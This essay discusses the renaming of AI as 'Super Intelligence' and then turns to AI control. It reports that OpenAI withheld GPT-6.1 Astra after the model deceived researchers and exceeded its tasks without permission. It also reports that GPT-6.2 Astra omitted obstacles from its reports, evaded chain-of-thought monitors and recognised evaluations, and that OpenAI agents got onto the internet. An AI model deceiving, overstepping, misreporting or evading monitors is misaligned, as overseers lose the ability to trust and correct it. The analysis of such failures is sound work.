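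Dropping "artificial" also removes information. The old name makes clear that the intelligence belongs to something people built, whereas in ordinary English a brilliant physicist could have super intelligence. The writer David Litt objects that the new name hides the people behind the technology. It also causes a problem for translators. When Michael Kratsios used the new term at the UN Security Council, the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı translated it as "süper yapay zeka" ("super artificial intelligence") in its headline, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Within two days of Trump's speech, the agency had put back the word he wanted to remove, presumably because readers needed it to know what Kratsios was talking about.

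### An earlier attempt: "computational intelligence"

Poole and Mackworth had also tried to drop "artificial." In their 1998 textbook with Randy Goebel, *Computational Intelligence: A Logical Approach*, they called the whole field "computational intelligence." Much like Trump, they found "artificial intelligence" confusing because people ask whether it is real intelligence.

The proposal failed. Other researchers already used "computational intelligence" for a family of methods, chiefly neural networks, fuzzy logic and evolutionary algorithms (which improve solutions through a process modelled on natural selection). In the early 2000s the neural networks society of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, renamed itself the Computational Intelligence Society, which helped fix this narrower meaning. Poole and Mackworth went back to "artificial intelligence" in the title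 of their next textbook. They called it the established name but warned readers that it caused confusion.

"Computational intelligence" was a more modest name than "Super Intelligence". It describes how the intelligence works, not how much of it there is, so it would suit a spam filter as well as a frontier model. Unlike its proponents, Trump can order several hundred government offices to use his term. But both terms have another meaning, and the confusion is worse with his. "Computational intelligence" came to mean one branch of AI research, and mistaking it for the whole field would be fairly harmless. "Superintelligence" already meant something much more powerful than anything the field had produced.

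The old name is also well established. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in WIRED, reports that a Google Scholar search for "artificial intelligence" returns roughly 7,420,000 results. A scientist who switches to "SI" still has to search for the old term to find nearly all of the earlier work. A bad name can still be worth replacing, but the new one has to be good enough to justify the trouble.

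### Have the systems outgrown a 1950s name?

The technology's capacities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term "first came into use", according to the order's preamble, as quoted by Schwartz. Nobody at Dartmouth in 1956 had a machine that could hold a conversation. The best program of that year, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in elementary logic, most of which students could have proved by hand. If the same term covers that program and an agent that can write and test software for hours, the public learns little from it about what has changed. Probably the best argument for the new name is that an official who still associates "artificial intelligence" with a clumsy chatbot could badly underestimate a frontier model, and the change might make that official look again.

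But the preamble is about what people envisioned, and the founders of AI envisioned a great deal. McCarthy and his co-authors listed language, networks of artificial neurons, creativity and self-improvement among the topics for their summer workshop, and they expected that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. In 1958 Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The founders underestimated how long it would take, and they did not foresee that the most successful method would be to train very large networks on most of the text on the internet. Today's systems far exceed the machines of the 1950s, but it is much less clear that they exceed what the founders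 hoped for.

Even if they did, it wouldn't follow that the field needs another name. "Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations, and the word survived the move to machines and then decades of enormous increases in speed. People generally rename a technology when the old name causes practical trouble, and mere improvement rarely does. A name that registers progress also goes out of date faster than one that doesn't. If "super" is the right word for the systems of 2026, then officials will need something stronger for better systems in 2028, and the English language does not have many adjectives above "super". (According to Schwartz, "supreme" was among the alternatives floated on Trump's social media.)

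The argument from progress also supports a narrower change than the one Trump made. The preamble describes frontier systems, but the order also renames simple prediction software, which has not outgrown the old label. If the White House had reserved "Super Intelligence" for the most capable models, its rule would at least have matched its reasoning. Whether those models deserve the word would still depend on measurements of what they can do, and the complaint about a 1955 label includes no such measurements.

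### Public acceptance and American leadership

The administration connects the name to growth and to competition with China. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that he wanted US documents "and hopefully the world's" to adopt the new term, according to a Fox News report cited by Stan. The Straits Times quotes him as saying he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", though he said law enforcement would rein in the sector if needed. He also repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax. *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) summarises the aim as making the United States the undisputed leader.

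Other officials took the same position. Kratsios opposed new international controls in his Security Council speech and, according to Anadolu Ajansı, also said that nothing justifies a pause in development. On the day of the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

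In these statements, officials argue for developing AI quickly under American leadership. Reporters added that the name is meant to make this goal easier to promote. Politico described the order as "an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). EFE similarly reported that the aim was to improve AI's image, in a story Público published as *Trump ordena que su Gobierno use el término "superinteligencia"* (2026). *Trump renombra la IA y asegura que “no es artificial”* (2026), from the Colombian magazine Semana, calls the change an attempt to alter how people present a technology that arouses both hope and concern. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, whom Stan cites, argued that the real message of the UN speech was that Trump doesn't want AI regulated at home or abroad.

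All of this is inference about motive, but it goes only slightly beyond what Trump said. He complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound bad, which is a complaint about image. The timing also fits, since less than a week before the speech, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about their dangers, had told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

Choosing a name to reassure people can be perfectly respectable. In the 1980s hospitals dropped "nuclear" from "nuclear magnetic resonance imaging", largely because the word alarmed patients. It referred to the nuclei of atoms and had nothing to do with radioactivity, so the shorter name, MRI, removed a false fear and probably persuaded some people to have scans they needed. Names can also change opinions of AI. In 2022 the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues ran two experiments, with about 1,000 people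 in total, that described automated decision systems using different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought the systems were and how they evaluated them, including how far they trusted them. If misplaced suspicion keeps people from using helpful AI tools, a better name could help.

The comparison with MRI also shows a weakness in the case for renaming AI. Hospitals removed a word that misled patients and added no praise, whereas Trump's order replaces a word that some people misunderstand with a boast. It is also unclear whether the new name will reassure anyone. Langer and colleagues did not test "super intelligence", and people who fear powerful machines may not feel better when the government calls those machines superintelligent.

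The argument about leadership conflicts with the order's own definition. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" makes sense if nobody has won super intelligence yet. But under the order every AI system already counts as SI, and China has plenty of AI systems. Trump could coherently describe a race towards superintelligence or declare that its era has begun, but he uses one term for both. American leadership also doesn't seem to depend on the new term, even for his supporters. Clark (2026), in *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence*, an article on the conservative site RedState, still uses the old term when presenting the order as "advancing AI leadership in the US".

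### Support outside the White House

Most of the name's prominent supporters are executives, such as Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk and Bezos, none of whom is an AI researcher. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of WIRED's account, the industry's leaders went along meekly at the White House lunch, and their silence allowed Trump to claim their blessing.

Trump also posted a document on Truth Social signed by him and six technology leaders: Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The six leaders' signatures most likely belong to the voluntary safety agreement that executives signed the same day, because an executive order needs only the president's signature. Stanciuc, however, describes the document as pages from the renaming order. The signatures are poor evidence that Pichai, Amodei or Brockman thinks "Super Intelligence" is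 a good name for what their companies sell.

Some people refused the new name for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Brit Hume and Charles Gasparino objected to compulsion, and Newsom's order kept the old term in use at California's agencies. Ted Lieu's refusal is more relevant to the case for the name, because he was willing to use "super intelligence" for a model that came close to deserving it. Parts of the industry still reserve the word for something that does not exist yet. Guy Zidkia, founder of mylo AI, told Giella that superintelligence is the next stage of AI's evolution. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. His boss, Zuckerberg, has adopted the government's name for Meta's existing systems.

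## The objection that the name hides the people behind AI

When Trump dropped "artificial", he removed the only part of the old name that refers to people having built the technology. In *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, a Time essay published on 23 October, Litt (2026) argued that public language already placed "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice". "Artifice" here means the work of making something. If Litt is right, the renaming worsens this imbalance, because it also adds "super" to the word that already gets too much emphasis.

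The makers matter because their decisions explain most of what a system does. People choose the text a model learns from and which answers to reward. They decide which tools an agent gets, when to release it and whether anyone checks its output. The sentence "Super Intelligence rejected her benefit claim" leaves out all of them, along with the official who bought the system, but so does "AI rejected her benefit claim". Litt has a point, but Trump removed a weak reminder of the makers when he dropped "artificial". The word implies that somebody made the system but not who, and after seventy years of use many readers probably don't notice even that.

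Some scholars want to describe language models in a way that acknowledges the people behind them. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in the journal Science in 2025 that large models are a cultural and social technology that lets people use information other people have accumulated. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi compares these models to writing and printing and calls them "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". On this account, much of the intelligence in a chatbot's answer belongs to the people who wrote the text it learned from. The description fits less well where a model has found a method that nobody had written down, though even then people picked the problems and decided what counted as correct.

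Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, also emphasizes the people behind AI but keeps the word "superintelligence". In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Weyl says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, and that separating AI from people makes systems dangerous and unproductive. His usage changes the term's meaning as much as Trump's does. Bostrom's collective superintelligence must far outperform any current cognitive system, so an existing society can't qualify.

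### The old name was vague too

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) deny that "artificial intelligence" was a reasonable description, an assumption made by people who defend the old name against Trump. They argue that "AI" can refer to a method, a single model, an app, a research field, the data centres behind it all, or a future machine that may never exist, and that speakers switch between these meanings without noticing. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI. It may not even be a single kind of technology, since the systems have little in common except that people group them together.

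Luccioni and LaCroix's best example is about climate change. In a 2026 interview, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel" over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate modelling, materials science and tracking wildlife are mostly small predictive ones. The data centres that need the extra fuel mainly serve large language models, which have so far been of little use in such work. Because both kinds of program are called "AI", people credit the large models with what the small ones do.

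Several critics think the term "artificial intelligence" was an advertisement from the start. Bender (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence* that McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name that would cover a collection of different research problems, appeal to a funder, and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. Bromwich (2026), in *Do You Want a Human World?*, adds that West Coast entrepreneurs took up the name half a century later because they wanted "a welcome for a new commodity", and had no interest in describing the machine fairly. If that is right, going back to "artificial intelligence" would do little to address Litt's complaint, because that name was promotional too.

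On 13 November, after a reported telecommunications failure had stopped all flights in the United States, a reporter at the White House asked whether an AI error might be the cause. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, recounts that Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, answered, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Mullin then said that nobody could rule anything out. Hendrix thinks he was almost joking. It would have been more useful to ask which program had failed, who supplied it and who was running it, but neither "AI" nor "SI" is specific enough to prompt those questions.

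Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they conclude that any policy meant to govern "AI" must fail if the term doesn't pick out a unified class. "Medicine" covers aspirin, insulin and vaccines, which have no common chemistry, yet governments regulate medicines by examining each product. Luccioni and LaCroix also cite laws that address particular uses, such as Colorado's rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems. They could answer that those laws are promising because they are specific. That supports the narrower conclusion that "AI" is adequate as the title of a law but poorly describes what the law forbids.

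The new name is just as vague, because it covers the same systems, and it adds a claim about how good they are. In the older sense, a system had to meet a demanding condition to count as "superintelligence", but the administration has applied the word to a category that never had a clear condition.

Stefano Quintarelli proposed the replacement name "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. People are unlikely to mistake something called SALAMI for a mind, but Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the name gives the field too much credit by implying that its research is always systematic. They prefer to name the exact tool. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing machines in human terms, similarly recommends describing a system by its proven capabilities. "A program that ranks job applications"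 is clearer than either official name. To satisfy Litt, a writer would also have to name the company that built it and the employer that used it.

### Real or simulated intelligence

Eric Sammons (2026), who writes for the Catholic magazine Crisis, defends the word "artificial" for a different reason in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*. He says that AI is remarkably good at mimicking human intelligence but has none of its own, so both words of the old name are accurate. In his view, "super intelligence" falsely implies that AI has actual intelligence and that this intelligence is superior to ours. Litt values "artificial" as a reminder that people made the thing, whereas Sammons takes it to mean that the thing is an imitation, like an artificial flower. A reader could therefore accept Litt's argument and still believe that the machine's intelligence is real.

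The philosopher Edward Feser provides the argument that Sammons needs in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report. Feser was responding to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature commentary in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and they treat intelligence as a matter of function, so silicon could have it just as brain tissue does.

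Chen and his co-authors use three tiers of evidence rather than one decisive test. As Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes them, the first tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the third revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 the group judged that frontier language models had reached the first two. They also said that general intelligence doesn't require superintelligence, so their case for real machine intelligence doesn't support calling it "super".

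Feser has three complaints about their definition:

- It is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually just tasks that require intelligence.
- It is too broad. Someone who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use the definition to tell gold from pyrite, and a good enough imitation of intelligence would meet the Nature definition too.
- It lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, and leaves out what intelligence is. Feser thinks it is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

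He then argues that computers can't have this ability, however well they perform, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. Feser takes this distinction from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. Chinese speakers pass in written questions, and the person looks up the shapes and passes back the shapes the rules prescribe. The answers make sense to the people outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Feser also compares the computer's performance to stage magic, where the audience knows that a trick isn't real magic, however good it is, because it relies on sleight of hand and illusion.

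A commenter on Feser's essay said that Feser begs the question as much as Chen and his colleagues do, and the charge has some merit. A neuron also responds only to physical and chemical signals. If that rules out understanding in a computer, it seems to rule it out in a brain too, unless human thought involves something beyond the brain. Feser, whose book on human nature is called *Immortal Souls*, believes that it does. Readers who don't share that belief need another reason to think the argument applies to computers but not to brains.

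None of this decides whether a system could be a superintelligence, because safety researchers define the term by performance. Some simulations do what they simulate, though Searle observed that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A simulated proof is a proof if every step is valid, and a program that "simulates" breaking into a bank's computers over a live connection has broken in. Feser accepts that better data and algorithms will produce ever more convincing simulations, and he gives no point at which the improvement must stop. A simulation that outperformed every human at nearly all intellectual work would meet Bostrom's definition, and the safety arguments about it would not change.

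The critics can also reply with an argument about performance. Luccioni and LaCroix compare tests of AI with IQ tests, which use a few puzzles to measure a skill and then use that skill to measure a general ability that nobody can observe. Either step can go wrong, so a high score on the chosen tasks may be weak evidence of ability on others. Superintelligence is defined as broad ability, so this is a serious worry when someone announces it on the basis of a few impressive results. More and better testing can reduce this worry, but Feser's can't be tested at all.

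Sammons's complaint also has a practical side. Rapaport (2026), an essay on the Turing test, argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent, since the social and moral problems arise when they accept its output at face value. A government that prints "Super Intelligence" above a benefits chatbot invites people to do that.

### Who may govern a superior intelligence?

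Steven Cash, a former CIA officer, runs The Steady State, an association of more than 400 former national security officials. His objection would hold even if the machines' intelligence were real. Cash (2026) argues in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* that people's institutions may govern an artefact because people made it, whereas "superior intelligence" describes a hierarchy with people at the bottom. Once people accept that hierarchy, they have to ask what an inferior may demand of a superior, a question democracies were supposed to have left behind with kings and emperors.

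Cash thinks Trump may have given himself a special place in this hierarchy. On 14 September, while refusing requests for oversight, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Cash compares this role to that of a great lord who may approach the king directly while lesser men stay back, and to that of a pontiff standing between God and the flock. He uses these comparisons, which he doesn't mean literally, to argue that political language often changes before political arrangements do.

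The order's wording weakens this argument. According to Hendrix, "Superior Intelligence" was one of the names Trump tried out in a poll before the UN speech, but he settled on "Super", which in everyday English can just mean very good. Trump also talks about the technology as a prize to own and use to beat China, not as something to bow to. He said "It's pure genius" in July 2025, and has since spoken mostly of winning it. Hendrix connects the renaming to the administration's stated goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

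Even a superior intelligence would have no right to rule, just as surgeons don't get extra votes because their patients obey them on many things. The political philosopher David Estlund made the general point in *Democratic Authority* (2008) with the retort "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Cash would presumably agree, since he fears that a name like this one encourages people to forget it. A legislature might also have every right to control a superintelligence but lack the means, and the safety researchers' argument about correction concerns the means.

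### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

Other critics object mainly that the word helps to sell the product. In The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"*, Alex Cranz describes a three-year branding exercise in which the people who stand to profit from AI draw attention to its future and away from its present problems. As an example of the result, Cranz cites the television drama *Cupertino*, in which an AI character wants its company's safety team back at work in time to avert an apocalypse.

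Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, says that AI leaders use ordinary words with private meanings to confuse the debate. When most people say "future", they mean next year, the next election or perhaps the next generation. According to Jarvis, these leaders mean the 10⁵⁴ people who might live one day, a number that makes any present injustice look trivial. He finds it absurd that they claim their own technology could doom humanity and then ask for unfettered control of it.

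*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay by O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives the fullest account of how this might work. In O'Sullivan's account, an executive who warns that AI could end humanity sounds like the person to put in charge of preventing it. The claim that somebody will build it anyway then justifies enormous spending and makes a pause look irresponsible. O'Sullivan calls the whole story "a strategy for power" and argues that regulators are preparing for hypothetical systems while warehouse workers work under software that times their movements.

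O'Sullivan's main example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Staff threatened to leave, Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan takes this to show that talk of saving humanity yields to profit when the two conflict. The episode is good evidence that a board can't restrain a company its investors want to see grow, but it has no bearing on whether a dangerous AI system is possible. Safety researchers also cite it to support their own case, because commercial pressure of that kind would make such a system more dangerous.

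The charge applies less well to Trump's label than Cranz suggests. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) describes the extinction story as a rival that is sidelining Trump's "super intelligence" and leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Trump calls such warnings a hoax, so he is not repeating them. Both the label and the warnings make the product sound powerful, but the evidence on this point is stronger against the label. Hendrix notes that Mark Zuckerberg used the government's term on Meta's third-quarter earnings call, whose audience is current and potential investors.

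A company's profit motive is a good reason to check its claims about AI risk, but it doesn't make those claims false. Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993 had no AI product to sell, and O'Sullivan's history of the idea begins well before there was an industry to benefit from it. Jarvis counts Eliezer Yudkowsky as the "primary prophet" of doom but also reports that he wants all AI development stopped until people are ready, which is hard to explain as promotion. People can also distrust the companies and fear what they make. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the public's consent.

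O'Sullivan's better argument is that who holds technological power is a political choice, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and he concedes that the early theorists clarified real questions about control and long-term risk. He suggests that workers should have a say in the software that manages them, that developers might have to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence would recognise the last two ideas, and they also asked for "strong public buy-in". Critics of superintelligence talk and many people who fear superintelligence agree that its arrival is not inevitable and that a few companies should not decide the matter alone.

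### A made thing can still escape

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that words like "rogue" and "autonomous" made a company's security failure seem like an odd quirk of a machine, when investigators could have treated it as an ordinary question of corporate responsibility, cybersecurity and product safety. Sinha (2026) argues more broadly in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that both panic about rogue minds and utopian hype rest on "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern and derail the law.

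Their advice about blame is sound, but following it doesn't reduce the risk. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program meant to spread quietly across the early internet. It copied itself much faster than he expected and disabled several thousand computers. He and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the program had clogged the network and the message reached few people in time. Nobody mistook the program for a mind, and everyone knew that a person had written it, but Morris still lost control of it. In 1990 a jury convicted him of a federal crime, and the court didn't have to pretend that he had been in control to hold him responsible.

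An agent that breaks out of its developer's systems could fit the same pattern, in which somebody at the company was careless and the software did something nobody there could stop. Emphasising the carelessness helps a court assign blame, but engineers need to understand what the software did if they are to prevent another breakout. Luccioni and LaCroix propose relying on laws that already apply to every company, such as negligence and consumer protection law. Those laws work well when a company can pay for the damage, but badly for the outcome safety researchers fear most, because there might be nobody left to sue afterwards.

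The critics' best reply is that every precaution against such an outcome also depends on people. Executives decide whether to train a model, engineers decide whether to connect it to the internet, and legislators can forbid either step. People who think of AI as a product with owners know whom to ask for those precautions. Whether the precautions would work depends on what the system can do, which may surprise its makers as much as anyone else.

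## OpenAI's withheld model and the objection that renaming is not control

On Monday 28 September 2026, the day before Trump signed the renaming order, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had deceived people and acted without permission. The timing invites criticism because the government told its staff to call such models "superintelligence" a day after a leading AI company admitted that it could not get one to stay within its instructions.

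Some Spanish-language coverage discussed the withheld model together with the technology executives' meeting at the White House, as the journalist Norman Powell did in Perfil's *No pueden confiar en lo que está diciendo la IA* (2026) ("They can't trust what the AI is saying"). The contrast is clearer in the headline of Corpas (2026), *Trump rebautiza la IA como "superinteligencia"*, according to which Trump renamed AI and left control of its development to the technology companies.

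Critics who draw this contrast may mean that the name is false, because a system that ignores its instructions can't be very intelligent. That claim is mistaken. They may instead mean that the government is working on the wrong problem, and that objection has some merit.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI shelved its newest model, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed it later the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for further directions.

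OpenAI found these problems in internal testing. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays the Journal's report that the model tried to deceive the company's researchers. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, describes an agent that exceeded the scope of its tasks, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a similar account from The New York Times. These accounts all seem to come from OpenAI and two newspapers, so the number of articles adds little evidence. But a company has no obvious reason to invent a fault that makes it cancel a product launch.

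The two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to draft an email to a landlord, and the agent sends it. The user can apologise to the landlord and remove the agent's access to the account. But if the agent also reports that the email is still in the drafts folder, the user doesn't know there is anything to fix.

After cancelling the release, OpenAI planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research, according to Davis (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the Journal's article. (A base model is the network before the later training that shapes how it behaves.) OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a safety document for a sibling model with the same version number, "GPT-6.1 Terra".

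OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, in a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. The shared name doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra uses the withheld model's base. Whether or not it does, OpenAI's customers got an improved Astra model a few weeks later than planned.

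### The White House accord

Executives from companies including Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI met Trump on 29 September, according to 24 Horas' *Trump quiere que la IA deje de llamarse así*. Europa Press' *Trump ordena renombrar la 'Inteligencia Artificial' como 'Súper Inteligencia'* (2026) reports that they committed to applying four layers of controls to their models. The signatories were most likely Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Amodei and Brockman, whose names appear beside Trump's on the document he posted. Qué!'s *Trump ordena que el Gobierno de EEUU deje de llamar a la* (2026) supports this for two of them, reporting that Zuckerberg and Pichai back the pact. If the list is right, Brockman signed for OpenAI a day after it confirmed that one of its models had failed the company's safety tests.

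Four layers are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous act in ten. If the misses are independent, all four layers miss the same act once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴). If the same weakness causes every miss, the figure stays at one in ten. Deception can be such a weakness, because testers, monitoring software and managers may all rely partly on a model's reports about its own work. The accord's value therefore depends more on whether some layers use evidence the model can't influence than on how many layers there are.

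The accord has been described as "morally binding". People can fairly blame a company that breaks it, but the accord is voluntary, so no regulator can fine the company for the breach and no court can order it to apply the controls. Consumer protection law may apply if a company misleads its customers about safety, with or without the accord.

Trump said the industry should set its own rules and the government would act against abuses, according to Perfil's *Trump defendió la autorregulación de la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Acting against abuses is worth doing, but it mostly happens after the harm, whereas controls on a model are supposed to prevent harm.

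Trump collected promises about control on the same day as the renaming, so it is unfair to say that he offered a name instead of control. A fairer complaint is that federal press officers now have to write "SI", while the safety measures are voluntary and the company that built the system may drop them whenever it likes. A president can set his own staff's wording with a signature, whereas binding rules for private developers would mostly need an act of Congress, where members have proposed several bills. But a lack of authority doesn't seem to be what held Trump back, since two weeks earlier he had refused requests for oversight and said that a smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

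### Ability and goals can vary independently

A critic who calls "super" absurd because GPT-6.1 Astra couldn't follow instructions is assuming that a more intelligent system would have been more obedient. Nick Bostrom argued against that assumption in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", which named the orthogonality thesis.

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. His thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so almost every point on the graph is a possible agent. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A more intelligent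 version would count faster and be better at dealing with anyone who tried to clear the beach, but those skills would give it no reason to lose interest in counting sand.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers object that certain goals are irrational in themselves, so a sufficiently rational agent would see this and give them up. Bostrom replies that he uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean skill at prediction and planning. A superintelligence that only wants to count grains of sand may not deserve to be called rational, but it would still out-plan everybody who tried to stop it. His reply depends partly on his definition, which may not satisfy a moral philosopher. But safety researchers also define superintelligence by performance,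 so the narrow sense is the relevant one here.

A more important limit is that the thesis describes possible agents and doesn't predict which ones a company will build. Training shapes skill and conduct together. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, and stopping to ask permission sometimes means not finishing, the same training may make the agent more skilful and less inclined to ask. If they also reward asking, skill and conduct may both improve. The thesis only rules out inferring skill from conduct or conduct from skill, but that is enough to defeat the critic's argument.

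Many intelligent people have worked against their employers. In 1944 British intelligence put Kim Philby in charge of its new section for countering Soviet espionage. Philby was a Soviet agent, but his superiors would have been wrong to conclude, when they found out, that he was unintelligent. Obedience is an equally poor sign of intelligence, since even a pocket calculator follows instructions.

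GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping should hardly change anyone's opinion of its intelligence, because both weak and strong agents overstep. A weak agent may misunderstand the limits of its task, while a strong one may understand them and overstep anyway to get the job done. The deception is very slight evidence of ability, because misleading a researcher can require some understanding of what the researcher believes. Even that is uncertain, since a system can produce false reports merely because training rewarded reports that sounded successful.

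If the episode bears on the name at all, it is because OpenAI caught the model. By Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard, a superintelligence trying to deceive its testers would have foreseen any check they could think of. GPT-6.1 Astra evidently did not, at least on the occasions OpenAI knows about. This counts against calling it a superintelligence in the strict sense, though few people thought it was one.

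### Why control can fall behind

The episode is much better evidence about control. Gangwar reports that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. That ability makes unauthorised action most serious, because fewer people are watching each step.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong, even if it is no worse at any given moment. Let p be the chance that an agent oversteps at one step of a job, and assume that the steps are independent. Over n steps, the chance that it oversteps at least once is

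1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 5% for a job of 50 steps and about 63% for a job of 1,000. A developer who makes an agent able to work twenty times longer therefore has to make each step about twenty times safer to keep the risk per job the same. Real steps aren't independent, and these numbers are only an illustration, but control can fall behind in this way even if no one becomes careless.

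The damage from each lapse can also grow. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it classed the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that a suitably equipped model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. An agent with these skills can do far more harm by exceeding its task than one that can only rearrange a calendar.

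GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release in November, gives some idea of whether control caught up. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reviews the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. OpenAI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a system does what its developers intend. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It was also more capable, and is the first model OpenAI has released to reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement.

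If GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, "about as well" suggests that OpenAI fixed much of what was wrong. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores still mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests tend to become more misleading as models improve. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave 5% of the time. They will also see 5% from a successor that recognises 80% of its tests but misbehaves in 25% of real tasks, two and a half times as often.

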